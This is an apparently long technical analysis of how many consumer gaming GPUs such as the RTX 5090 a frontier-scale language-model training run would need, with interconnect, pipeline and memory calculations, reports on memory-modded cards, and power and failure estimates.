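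MegaTrain reports that its RTX 3090 test used 103.7 GB of host memory, about 7 bytes per parameter, but it also gives 12 bytes per parameter as the minimum. Either the test stored part of the training state in fewer bits or the measurement missed some of it. A buyer who wants to repeat the test should plan for at least 168 GB of host memory.

RoundPipe addresses the idle time that arises when several cards share a model. In pipeline parallelism, each card handles a group of layers and passes its activations to the next card. The groups rarely take equally long. The last part of a language model, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, is much larger than an ordinary layer, so the other cards have to wait for the card that handles it. With Llama 3.1 8B, waiting can take up 30% of the time.

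Luo, Gao and colleagues observed that with offloading, a layer need not stay on a particular card, because its weights are copied from host memory anyway. Their system, RoundPipe, assigns groups of layers to the cards in turn. A backward pass with recomputation takes about three times as long as a forward pass, so RoundPipe typically puts three times as many layers in a forward group as in a backward group. In simulations based on measured layer times, the cards were idle less than 4.5% of the time.

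On a server with eight RTX 4090s, RoundPipe was 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best existing system for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It was also at least 76% as fast as existing systems running on eight A800s, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. The paper prices the two servers at $2.32 and $8.16 an hour, so at 76% of the speed, each token costs 63% less on the 4090s.

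This comparison makes the gaming cards look somewhat better than they are. With 32-bit accumulation, an RTX 4090 has only about 53% of an A800's peak speed, so the existing systems must have used the A800s less efficiently. When Luo, Gao and colleagues ran RoundPipe on the A800s, it was up to 1.47 times as fast as those systems. The gap is therefore narrow largely because of better software, which owners of data-center GPUs can also use.

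RoundPipe was also the only system tested that could adapt a 235-billion-parameter model with LoRA on the 24 GB cards. This took at least 502 GB of host memory, far more than an ordinary desktop has.

### Days or years

A model that fits on a card may still take far too long to pretrain. At MegaTrain's 341 tokens per second, the RTX 3090 needs about 8 hours to fine-tune its 14-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, or three and a half days for 100 million. Pretraining takes far more text. A common rule from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 DeepMind study, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which here means 280 billion tokens:

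2.8×10¹¹ tokens / 341 tokens per second ≈ 8.2×10⁸ seconds ≈ 26 years

Developers now often use trillions of tokens even for models of this size. With 10 trillion, the run would take about 930 years.

At LLMQ's rates on four RTX 4090s, training times are more practical, at least for small models. All the times below assume 20 tokens per parameter and no interruptions.

| Parameters | Tokens per second | Tokens needed | Time |
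|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71,000 | 30 billion | 5 days |
| 7 billion | 16,500 | 140 billion | 98 days |
| 14 billion | 7,800 | 280 billion | 1.1 years |
| 32 billion | 3,400 | 640 billion | 6 years |

Doubling a model's size roughly quadruples the training time, because each token takes twice as much arithmetic and the model needs twice as many tokens. None of the memory-saving methods for full training reduces the number of operations, and recomputation increases it. Offloading lets someone with a few gaming cards fine-tune models that would otherwise need a data-center server, but it does not let them pretrain those models in a useful amount of time.

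### Cards with more memory

More memory on the card reduces the need for these methods, and Chinese workshops add it by rebuilding gaming cards. A standard RTX 4090 has twelve 2 GB memory chips, all on one side of the board. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes a rebuilt card with chips on both sides and a board much like the older RTX 3090's, which has 24 places for memory chips.

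To build such a card, a technician removes the GPU and memory chips from the original board and solders them onto a new one with twelve more memory chips. Another Tom's Hardware article describes how a technician known as VIK-on did this with a $142 kit and extra chips from broken cards. The card also needed modified firmware, which VIK-on got from a leak. The work takes special tools and a lot of skill, but repair shops in China have both. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports that some of these shops salvage parts from dead export-controlled cards and build versions with more memory than Nvidia's own.

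The practice has spread beyond individual repairs. Refitted 48 GB cards have sold for about $3,400 in China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400*. AutoDL, a Chinese cloud company, has rented out 48 GB versions of the RTX 4090D and 32 GB versions of the RTX 4080 Super, according to Tom's Hardware. TweakTown also reports signs that these conversions are growing in scale.

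Reports of refitted RTX 5090s are less reliable. Tom's Hardware reported in *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* that a 96 GB version was listed in September 2026 for less than $4,000. That is about half the price of an ordinary RTX 5090 on Amazon two months later. Gerke questioned both the price and the specifications in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*.

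VIK-on thinks a 96 GB RTX 5090 that turned up in November is based on an RTX Pro 6000, which has 96 GB from the factory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* reports a 128 GB version at $13,000, but the description called it a prototype.

Refitting a card adds memory but doesn't make its chip faster. Holding the training state of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 24 refitted 48 GB cards or 47 standard RTX 4090s. The 24 cards have about half as many processors, so they would take about twice as long to train the model, unless the 47 lost much of their time to communication.

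Buyers who can get the RTX Pro 5500 have little reason to refit an RTX 5090 with more memory. The RTX Pro 5500 comes with 84 GB from the factory and costs $11,400, or about $136 per gigabyte, compared with $240 for an RTX 5090 at the November price. One drawback is its memory bandwidth, which Lilly gives as 1,398 GB/s, 22% less than the RTX Pro 6000's 1,792 GB/s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*, Nvidia had previously offered 84 GB only on the RTX Pro 6000D, a card exclusive to China.

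Eight RTX Pro 5500s have 672 GB of memory in total. Without offloading, they could hold the fully sharded training state of a 32-billion-parameter model and still have 160 GB for activations. Pretraining that model on 640 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10²³ FLOP. If each card reaches the estimated 838 TFLOP/s in FP8 and the run achieves half of that, pretraining would take about 14 months.

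## How the links between cards limit joint training

Pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters or more in a reasonable time takes more than eight workstation cards. Cards that train one model together exchange data throughout the run, and a card does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data. How long the cards wait depends on how developers divide the work and on the speed of the links between them.

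### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, the cards average the gradients from their separate texts so that every copy of the model makes the same update. They do this once per batch, the set of texts used for one update. The amount of data they exchange is proportional to the number of parameters and does not depend on the amount of text in the batch.

In pipeline parallelism, each card handles a group of layers. It sends the activations of its last layer to the next card and gets back a gradient of the same size in the backward pass. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives the size of one transfer as the number of tokens times the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) times the bytes per number. Larger models therefore send more per transfer only because they are wider. For example, 4,096 tokens in a model with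 a width of 8,192 produce a transfer of 67 MB in BF16.

The drawback of a pipeline is idle time. Developers split the batch into microbatches, often of one or two texts, and feed them through one after another. The last card is idle until the first microbatch reaches it. The backward pass runs in the opposite direction, so the last card also finishes first and is idle until the others finish. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the idle time, as a share of working time, as (p − 1)/m for p cards and m microbatches.

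Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across cards. Each card computes part of every result, and the cards have to add up their parts before they can continue. For each layer, they do this twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, for every microbatch.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across cards. In each layer, a card sends its tokens' activations to the cards that hold the chosen experts and receives the results back. The backward pass repeats both steps. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that the volume of this traffic depends on how many experts each token uses, and that adding experts to the model does not increase it.

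The table gives the approximate number of bytes each card sends in BF16. P is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens in a microbatch, h the width, K the number of experts per token, and n the number of cards that share the work.

| Method | What cards send | How often | Bytes sent per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | gradients | once per batch | 4P × (n − 1)/n |
| Pipeline | activations and their gradients | once each way per microbatch | 2Th each way |
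| Tensor | partial results | four times per layer and microbatch | 16Th × (n − 1)/n per layer |
| Expert | activations and their gradients | four times per layer and microbatch | 8TKh × (n − 1)/n per layer |

Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B's training run, for example, used 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

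### PCIe, NVLink and server networks

An RTX 5090 exchanges data over PCIe 5.0 at up to 128 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s over NVLink for an H200. Links between servers are even slower.

| Link | GB/s in each direction, per card |
|---|---|
| RTX 4090, PCIe 4.0 | 32 |
| RTX 5090, PCIe 5.0 | 64 |
| H100 or H200, NVLink | 450 |
| B200, NVLink | 900 |
| Network in the Puro-2B cluster of RTX 5090s | 6.25 |
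| Network in recent H100 and B200 clusters | 50 |

The Puro-2B figure is low because eight cards share one 50 GB/s adapter. Data-center servers usually have an adapter of that speed for every GPU. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes servers with four H100s and one such adapter per GPU. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s in which each eight-GPU server has eight 400-gigabit (50 GB/s) ports.

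NVLink's advantage over PCIe is much larger in practice than the specifications suggest. On paper, the H200's NVLink has seven times the bandwidth of the RTX 5090's PCIe connection, but the H200 also calculates 4.7 times as fast, so it has only 1.5 times as much bandwidth per operation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that switch chips in NVLink servers let every GPU communicate with any other at full speed at the same time. In a PCIe server, the traffic of all the cards runs through the host processors and competes for the same paths.

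### The detour through host memory

Gaming cards also cannot send data directly to one another. Nvidia confirmed this for the RTX 4090 in the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* and for the RTX 50 series in a reply in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*. The data has to pass through the host computer's memory instead, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Confirms GeForce Cards Lack P2P Support* explains. Every byte is therefore transferred twice, first from one card to memory and then from memory to the other card.

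Neither forum reply gives a reason for the restriction. The motive is probably commercial, as with the halved accumulation rate, because games have little use for direct transfer and Nvidia offers it on its professional and data-center cards. The restriction was in software, and the Puro-2B team (Luo, Cui and colleagues) removed it on their own servers and took measurements with and without it. In an all-reduce, the operation that averages gradients, every card contributes data and receives the combined result.

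| Measurement on RTX 5090s | Standard transfer | Direct transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Between two cards, one way | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Between two cards, both ways | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Delay per transfer | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| All-reduce, 4 cards on one processor | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 8 cards in one server | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s |

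Direct transfer nearly doubles the eight-card speed. The four-card result shows that the server's layout matters too. Each server has two processors with four cards attached to each, and direct transfer slows from 46 to 27 GB/s when data has to cross between the processors. The team also warns that indirect transfer can be faster on processors that are poor at passing data between PCIe devices.

Sources disagree on whether workstation cards support direct transfer. Luo, Cui and colleagues describe it as disabled on all GPUs outside the data-center range, but Nvidia's reply about the RTX 5090 lists the professional desktop cards as supporting it. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) reports a test of four RTX A5000 workstation cards that supports Nvidia's account. Two of the cards exchanged data at 5.27 GB/s with direct transfer and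 3.05 GB/s without it. These two also had an NVLink bridge, but a pair connected only by PCIe was just as fast, because the messages were small and a fixed delay made up most of the transfer time. If the RTX Pro 5500 follows the earlier professional cards, it will support direct transfer from the start.

### When computation outweighs the exchange

In a common form of all-reduce, the cards form a ring and cut their gradients into n pieces. Over n − 1 rounds, each card passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values. Another n − 1 rounds distribute the finished sums. Each card therefore sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients, and the exchange takes

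time = 2(n − 1)/n × gradient bytes / bandwidth

The bandwidth here is what Nvidia's test program calls bus bandwidth, which already includes this factor, according to the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*. A model with 2 billion parameters has 4 GB of BF16 gradients, which eight cards at 14.75 GB/s exchange in 1.75 × 4 / 14.75 ≈ 0.5 seconds. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB, which takes 1.75 × 140 / 14.75 ≈ 17 seconds. Direct transfer shortens these times to about 0.3 and 9 seconds.

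Seventeen seconds is a long or a short time depending on how much each card calculates between exchanges. With T tokens per card in each batch and a sustained speed of F FLOP/s, the calculation takes 6PT/F seconds. The exchange takes 4P(n − 1)/n divided by the bandwidth B. The two times are equal when

T = 2(n − 1)/(3n) × F/B

The number of parameters cancels out, so T doesn't depend on the model's size. At the 238 TFLOP/s per card that Luo, Cui and colleagues sustained, T is about 9,400 tokens with standard transfer on eight cards. With ten times as many tokens per card, the exchange adds at most 10% to the run time. It can add less because the backward pass computes the last layers' gradients first, and the cards can exchange these while computing the earlier ones.

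Puro-2B was well above this level. Each update used 1,536 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 6.3 million tokens in all. In the first phase, on 24 cards, each card's share was equivalent to 262,000 tokens, and the published run time implies about 12.9 seconds per update. At the measured speed with direct transfer, exchanging the gradients takes about 0.4 seconds, or 3% of the update. Standard transfer would take 0.9 seconds and would have made the run about 4% slower. Nvidia's restriction therefore has very little effect on training a small model on a few servers.

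In the second phase the team used 96 cards but kept the batch size the same, so each card did a quarter as much work per update. With perfect scaling each update would have taken 3.2 seconds, but it took about 4.1, and speed per card fell from 238 to 192 TFLOP/s. Luo, Cui and colleagues note that gradient exchange took up a larger share of each update. That share would be about a tenth if bandwidth stayed at the 24-card level. The team also lengthened its pipelines from two cards to four. If each microbatch still contained two texts, idle time would have risen from 1.6% to 9.4% of working time. Together the two effects would explain about two-thirds of the slowdown. By the same estimate, standard transfer would have made the 96-card run about 12% slower.

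Exchanging gradients becomes a bigger bottleneck as more cards share a batch. Suppose 1,000 RTX 5090s trained a 70-billion-parameter model with Puro-2B's batch size, leaving aside how the model would fit in memory. Each card would process its 6,300 tokens in 11 seconds, but the exchange would take 14 seconds even at the 24-card speed with direct transfer. A larger batch would help, but Epoch AI notes that adding text to each update brings diminishing returns beyond a critical batch size. Developers could also exchange gradients less often, as they do over home internet connections, but this changes how the model learns.

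### Software for servers without NVLink

Full sharding works poorly over PCIe because the cards have to exchange weights for every layer in each forward and backward pass. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fully sharded system on gaming cards spent about 70% of its training time on communication. Their own system, RoundPipe, moves both activations and weights through host memory, so the lack of direct transfer between cards doesn't affect it.

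Since data passes through host memory anyway, LLMQ leaves the weights there after the first pass, and later passes read them without another exchange between cards. LLMQ also replaces Nvidia's standard communication routines with plain memory copies, which use the PCIe link better and leave the processing cores free for arithmetic. On four RTX 4090s with standard transfer, this raised the training speed of a 14-billion-parameter model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. On four L40S server cards, which support direct transfer, the same change raised it only from 9,500 to 9,900.

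A newer system, *SlideDP* (2026), fine-tunes models on four RTX 4090s with the training state in host memory. It sustained 429 to 470 TFLOP/s, or 65 to 71% of the four cards' combined BF16 peak, on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but only 240 TFLOP/s on a model with 72 billion. Good software can therefore use most of a single PCIe server's computing power on a medium-sized model. However, these systems ran on one server. The largest gaming-card training cluster with published measurements appears to be Puro-2B's, which has 96 cards.

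### Why very large models are harder

Luo, Cui and colleagues used only data and pipeline parallelism, and placed the cards of each pipeline close together in the same server. They rejected tensor parallelism because it requires the cards to exchange data several times in every layer.

A typical model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. If eight RTX 5090s split every layer, a microbatch of 4,096 tokens makes each card send

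16 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 7/8 × 80 ≈ 37.6 GB

At 14.75 GB/s the exchange takes 2.5 seconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.9 seconds. Direct transfer reduces the exchange to 1.4 seconds, which is still longer than the arithmetic. Eight H200s would need about 0.2 seconds for the arithmetic and 0.08 seconds for the exchange at NVLink's nominal speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says eight-way tensor parallelism is 10 to 30 times slower over PCIe and advises against splitting layers among more than two cards. By comparison, an eight-card pipeline for the same model does 0.3 seconds of arithmetic, then sends 67 MB from card to card in about 2 milliseconds.

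Larger batches do not help, because communication and arithmetic both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The cards can also do little other work during the exchange, since the next calculation usually needs its result. Only a wider model improves the ratio of arithmetic to communication. With standard transfer, the two would take equal time at a width of about 25,000, roughly three times that of the 70-billion-parameter model. Puro-2B has a width of 2,048, so with eight-way tensor parallelism, communication would have taken about twelve times as long as arithmetic.

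Developers can train large dense models without tensor parallelism by using longer pipelines, but then the batch has to keep all of them full. With d copies of the pipeline and M microbatches in the whole batch, each pipeline gets M/d of them, and idle time as a share of working time is

(p − 1) × d / M

which is close to the total number of cards divided by the number of microbatches. Falcon-180B shows what this means at scale. With a batch of 4 million tokens and microbatches of 2,048 tokens, its 64 pipelines of eight stages would be idle for 23% as long as they work. If its GPUs had used pipelines of 64 stages in place of tensor parallelism, idle time would have been twice the working time. Giving each card several separate groups of layers reduces this. The Megatron-LM paper calculates that v groups per card divide the idle time by v but multiply the pipeline's traffic by v. PCIe can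 handle some of that extra traffic within a server, because pipeline transfers are small.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder because they do little arithmetic for their size. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, uses about 37 billion parameters per token and sends each token to eight experts per layer. Each card sends about 401 kilobytes per token per layer when eight cards share the experts, according to the formula for expert parallelism. The table compares the time to send this data with the time for the arithmetic, assuming the exchange runs at the all-reduce speeds above on PCIe and at nominal speed on other links. The rows for exchange between servers assume seven-eighths of the traffic leaves the server.

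| Hardware | Exchange (microseconds) | Arithmetic (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| H200, NVLink | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| H200, between servers | 8 | 3.2 |
| RTX 5090, PCIe, direct transfer | 15 | 15 |
| RTX 5090, PCIe, standard transfer | 27 | 15 |
| RTX 5090, between servers | 64 | 15 |

Data-center GPUs have the same problem when traffic leaves NVLink. Nvidia's mixture-of-experts report finds that unoptimized expert exchange can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when the experts are spread over several servers. Sending activations in FP8 and overlapping the exchange with other work reduce the lost time on any hardware, but the RTX 5090 loses more time before these fixes, mainly because eight cards share one network adapter.

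The best arrangement for gaming cards is probably to keep each layer's experts inside one server. A DeepSeek-V3 layer has about 185 GB of training state, and a server with eight RTX 5090s has 256 GB of memory, so it could hold one layer. A pipeline of about 61 such servers could hold the model. Each card would still spend at least half its time on communication unless the software overlapped communication with arithmetic. A pipeline that long also needs a very large batch.

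Nvidia's data-center systems can split a single layer across many more GPUs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports training a model called Internal-2T on 12,288 GPUs, with 64-way tensor and expert parallelism and no pipeline parallelism. Speed per GPU fell by only 2% between 4,096 and 12,288 GPUs when the batch grew with the cluster. With a fixed batch, doubling the cluster from 6,144 GPUs reduced speed per GPU by 8%. Puro-2B lost slightly more, 10% per doubling between 24 and 96 cards, but on a cluster more than a hundred times smaller.

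The RTX Pro 5500's 84 GB of memory would shorten the pipelines, since each card could hold more layers. But if it computes twice as fast as the RTX 5090 and has the same PCIe link, it would need twice as many tokens per card to keep the gradient exchange to the same share of the run's time. Tensor and expert parallelism would waste even more of its speed.

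## How many consumer cards a frontier training run would need

Puro-2B's measured speeds are the best available basis for an estimate. Luo and colleagues trained the model, which has about 2 billion parameters, from random weights in two phases.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 | – |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Days | 10.4 | 7.2 | 17.6 |
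| Card-hours | 6,000 | 16,500 | 22,514 |
| TFLOP/s per card | 238 | 192 | – |
| Compute cost | $1,840 | $5,050 | $6,890 |

On 15 tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, Puro-2B beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B overall and came close to the later Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team ran the tests itself. A cheaper version, with half as many tokens in the second phase, cost $4,370 and also beat Qwen2-1.5B. The team estimates that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, would cost $719,000. That model is larger, and part of the cost gap probably comes from pricing the RTX 5090 at an owner's costs instead of a market rent.

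The $6,890 covers repeating the final run once, with the recipe known and the data ready. It leaves out collecting and cleaning the data, the small test models that guided the choice of data, failed runs, later fine-tuning, evaluation and salaries. The team also excludes processors, storage and networking from the figure. Yanfu Investments, an investment firm, provided computing resources for the project.

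With four times as many cards, the cluster processed only 3.2 times as many tokens per second, because gradient exchange and idle time in the pipelines took up a larger share of each update.

### Counting the cards

The number of cards for a run follows from the speed each one sustains:

cards = total FLOP / (achieved FLOP/s per card × seconds)

At 192 TFLOP/s, one RTX 5090 completes about 1.5×10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so completing 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would take about 67,000 cards. Puro-2B took about 1.7×10²² FLOP, roughly a six-thousandth as much. Its 96-card cluster would need about 170 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP.

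| Training compute (FLOP) | Comparable run or threshold | Cards at 192 TFLOP/s | Cards at 64 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act threshold | 6,700 | 20,100 |
| 2×10²⁵ | GPT-4's generation | 13,400 | 40,200 |
| 10²⁶ | upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 67,000 | 201,000 |
| 5×10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 335,000 | 1,005,000 |

A longer run needs fewer cards, and extending it to 180 days halves each figure in the table. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also notes, in its analysis of data movement, that runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and software become outdated and developers don't want to release an obsolete model.

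### Why a large model would run more slowly

The last column of the table assumes a third of Puro-2B's speed, because 192 TFLOP/s is optimistic for a frontier model. Puro-2B fits on two to four cards, and the team could avoid splitting individual layers between cards. A model suited to 10²⁶ FLOP is hundreds of times larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense model with N parameters takes 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so

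N = √(10²⁶ / 120) ≈ 9.1×10¹¹

or about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. If the model has 120 layers, each layer has 7.6 billion parameters. The weights and gradients of a single layer take up 30 GB even if the optimizer state is spread thinly over the whole cluster. That leaves almost no room for activations on a 32 GB card, so developers would have to use tensor parallelism and split every layer across a server's eight cards.

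A dense model of this size has a width of about 25,000. At that width, eight RTX 5090s with standard transfer spend as much time exchanging partial results as calculating, which cuts the rate per card from Puro-2B's best of 238 TFLOP/s to 119.

Pipelines lose more time. Suppose each server holds six layers, so that 20 servers hold one copy of the model and a cluster of 200,000 cards holds 1,250 copies. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens would contain about 15,400 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 12 per copy. The cards would then be idle for 1.5 times as long as they work, which leaves 47 TFLOP/s per card. Better scheduling could raise this to at most 73 TFLOP/s, because an update cannot finish before a text has passed through all 120 layers and back, which takes 24 seconds. Exchanging gradients would add a few seconds per update unless the software overlapped it with other work.

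A third of 192 TFLOP/s is 64 TFLOP/s, or about 20% of the card's peak for Puro-2B's mixture of FP8 and BF16. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35%, a range that includes this 20%, for pretraining on the H800, a data-center GPU with the H100's peak speed but slower links. If the RTX 5090 achieved the same range, a 10²⁶ run would take between 112,000 and 262,000 cards. Puro-2B lost about 10% of its speed per card each time the cluster doubled. As a cruder check, the same loss at every doubling from 96 to 67,000 cards would leave 69 TFLOP/s, which is close to 64.

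Mixture-of-experts models would probably do no better on these cards, because exchanging data between experts takes at least as long as the arithmetic unless the software overlaps the two. Keeping the training state in host memory would remove the need to split layers, but each full copy of this model would need about 18 terabytes of it, and the published systems that work this way ran on one server.

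### The ceiling on cluster size

Adding cards eventually stops helping, even in a data center, because each card in a larger cluster works on a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP and moves 3d² numbers. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data to only a quarter, and below a certain size the card spends most of its time waiting for data.

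Epoch AI calculated in 2024 how far data-center GPUs could go before this happens. In three months, they could train dense models efficiently up to about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, which is 200 times a 10²⁶ run. Beyond that, a cluster could still grow at lower efficiency until it reached what Epoch calls the latency wall, which comes from the fixed delay of every message. A model with N parameters and a batch of B tokens needs 20N/B updates. With tensor parallelism, each update includes at least four exchanges per layer, one after another. All of these have to fit into the training time, so

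N ≤ (training time × B) / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

For a three-month training run with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the limit is a model with about 400 trillion parameters, trained with about 2×10³¹ FLOP.

Longer delays would not stop gaming cards from completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A ring all-reduce among eight cards takes 14 steps, or about 200 microseconds if each step takes the 14.3 microseconds that Luo and colleagues measured for standard transfer. The limit on training compute is inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so this delay would lower it to about 4×10²⁸ FLOP.

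Low bandwidth is a much tighter constraint. In the layout above, the cards split layers only within a server, so only one server can work on a given text at any moment. A batch of 15,400 texts keeps at most 15,400 servers busy, or 123,000 cards. Over 90 days they complete

123,000 × 119×10¹² × 7.776×10⁶ ≈ 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP

More cards would not raise this total, so it is the ceiling for RTX 5090s in this layout. It is about 175 times lower than Epoch's figure for data-center GPUs. The comparison is rough, because Epoch's calculation lets the batch size grow with the size of the AI model being trained. But Epoch found that the H100 has a lower ceiling than the older A100, because its memory and links did not speed up as much as its arithmetic, and RTX 5090s have far weaker links than either. Nvidia's data-center systems can split a layer across 64 GPUs, which puts much more computing power on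 each text.

Developers could raise the ceiling in several ways:

- Direct transfer between cards would increase it by about 30%, to 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP.
- RTX Pro 5500s would roughly double it, to 2.2×10²⁶, if they have twice the RTX 5090's arithmetic speed and support direct transfer.
- A larger batch would raise it in proportion. However, a 2024 study that Epoch cites puts the critical batch size at 17.75 × tokens^0.47. For 18 trillion tokens that is about 30 million, half of DeepSeek-V3's batch.
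- Splitting each text between servers would let more cards work at once, but it would send more data over the slowest links in the cluster.

Under the same study's rule for batch size, data-center GPUs would start to lose efficiency at about 3×10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2×10²⁸. Epoch therefore considers larger batches the most promising way past the limits it identified, but says there is little solid published research on how far batch size can be increased.

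### Power, servers and failures

At full power, 67,000 RTX 5090s draw about 39 megawatts, and 201,000 draw 116. Cards waiting for data draw less. If the rest of the servers and the cooling add another 50%, the site needs between 58 and 173 megawatts. The cards alone would use 83 to 250 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, which would cost $8 million to $25 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

With the same mixture of FP8 and BF16 and a utilization of 35%, about 24,000 H100s could complete the run in 90 days and would draw 17 megawatts. The RTX 5090 cluster needs about eight times as many chips and seven times as much power if its cards sustain 64 TFLOP/s.

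The cards would fill 8,400 servers at Puro-2B's rate, or 25,000 at a third of that rate. Puro-2B's 12 servers have 24 network ports between them. The same design with 8,400 servers would have almost 17,000 ports and need several layers of switches, so messages between distant servers would pass through more equipment. At Puro-2B's hourly price, the run would cost $45 million to $135 million, which probably excludes the cost of the network.

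Cards would also fail often at this scale. If each card fails once in ten years on average, a 96-card cluster has a failure about every 38 days, a 67,000-card cluster every 78 minutes, and a 201,000-card cluster every 26 minutes. In ordinary training, every card has to finish its share of the work before the next update, so one failed card can stop the whole run until the software restarts from its last saved state. If each failure stops the run for ten minutes, the 67,000-card cluster loses about an eighth of its time and the 201,000-card cluster more than a third. Spare servers and faster restarts would reduce the loss.

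The ten-year figure is only an illustration. Epoch says many GPUs fail during a long run, but treats this as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit on scale. Puro-2B's published times count only active training, so they provide little evidence about failures. Luo and colleagues say data-center GPUs are generally expected to be more stable than consumer cards.

### Frontier runs and clusters in 2026

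Kaplan disclosed that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so 67,000 to 201,000 RTX 5090s would be more than enough for those models. According to backslashN, Anthropic's post says they often used "considerably less".

Anthropic's largest models may have used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, based on the company's overall supply of chips. That would take 670,000 cards at Puro-2B's speed, or 2 million at a third of that speed. In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggested 3×10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. He had earlier estimated the same amount for the Claude Opus 4 models, but the disclosure led him to consider a figure about a quarter as large.

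Estimates for other developers could be off by more than that. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimates of training compute can be wrong by up to a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have an estimate. In its search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch inferred compute from test scores when developers had disclosed too little to calculate it directly. This method probably overstates the compute of developers who train unusually efficiently, since a high score might come from better methods. The card count for Grok 4 is therefore much less certain than the one for a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP.

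Leading developers have far more computing power than one run of this size needs. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power). The last column converts them to RTX 5090s by peak speed, at 4.7 cards per H100.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | RTX 5090s with the same peak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 8.2 million |
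| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 5.6 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 4.7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 2.9 million |

These totals cover research, training and inference. They are also a year old, and OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years. The 201,000 RTX 5090s match about 43,000 H100s in peak speed, or 2.4% of OpenAI's total. But the 5090s would draw more than half the roughly 200 megawatts that OpenAI's fleet used at the end of 2023.

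The largest individual data centers held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It estimates that a frontier site could sustain 3×10²⁰ FLOP/s in 8-bit training. At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about four days, so a frontier developer could repeat a failed run within a week, while the owner of a gaming-card cluster would need another three months.

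### Experiments and reinforcement learning

The final training run accounts for a small part of the computing that goes into a model. Before it, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on computing for research and development.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
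|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their figures cover 12 months between mid-2024 and September 2025.

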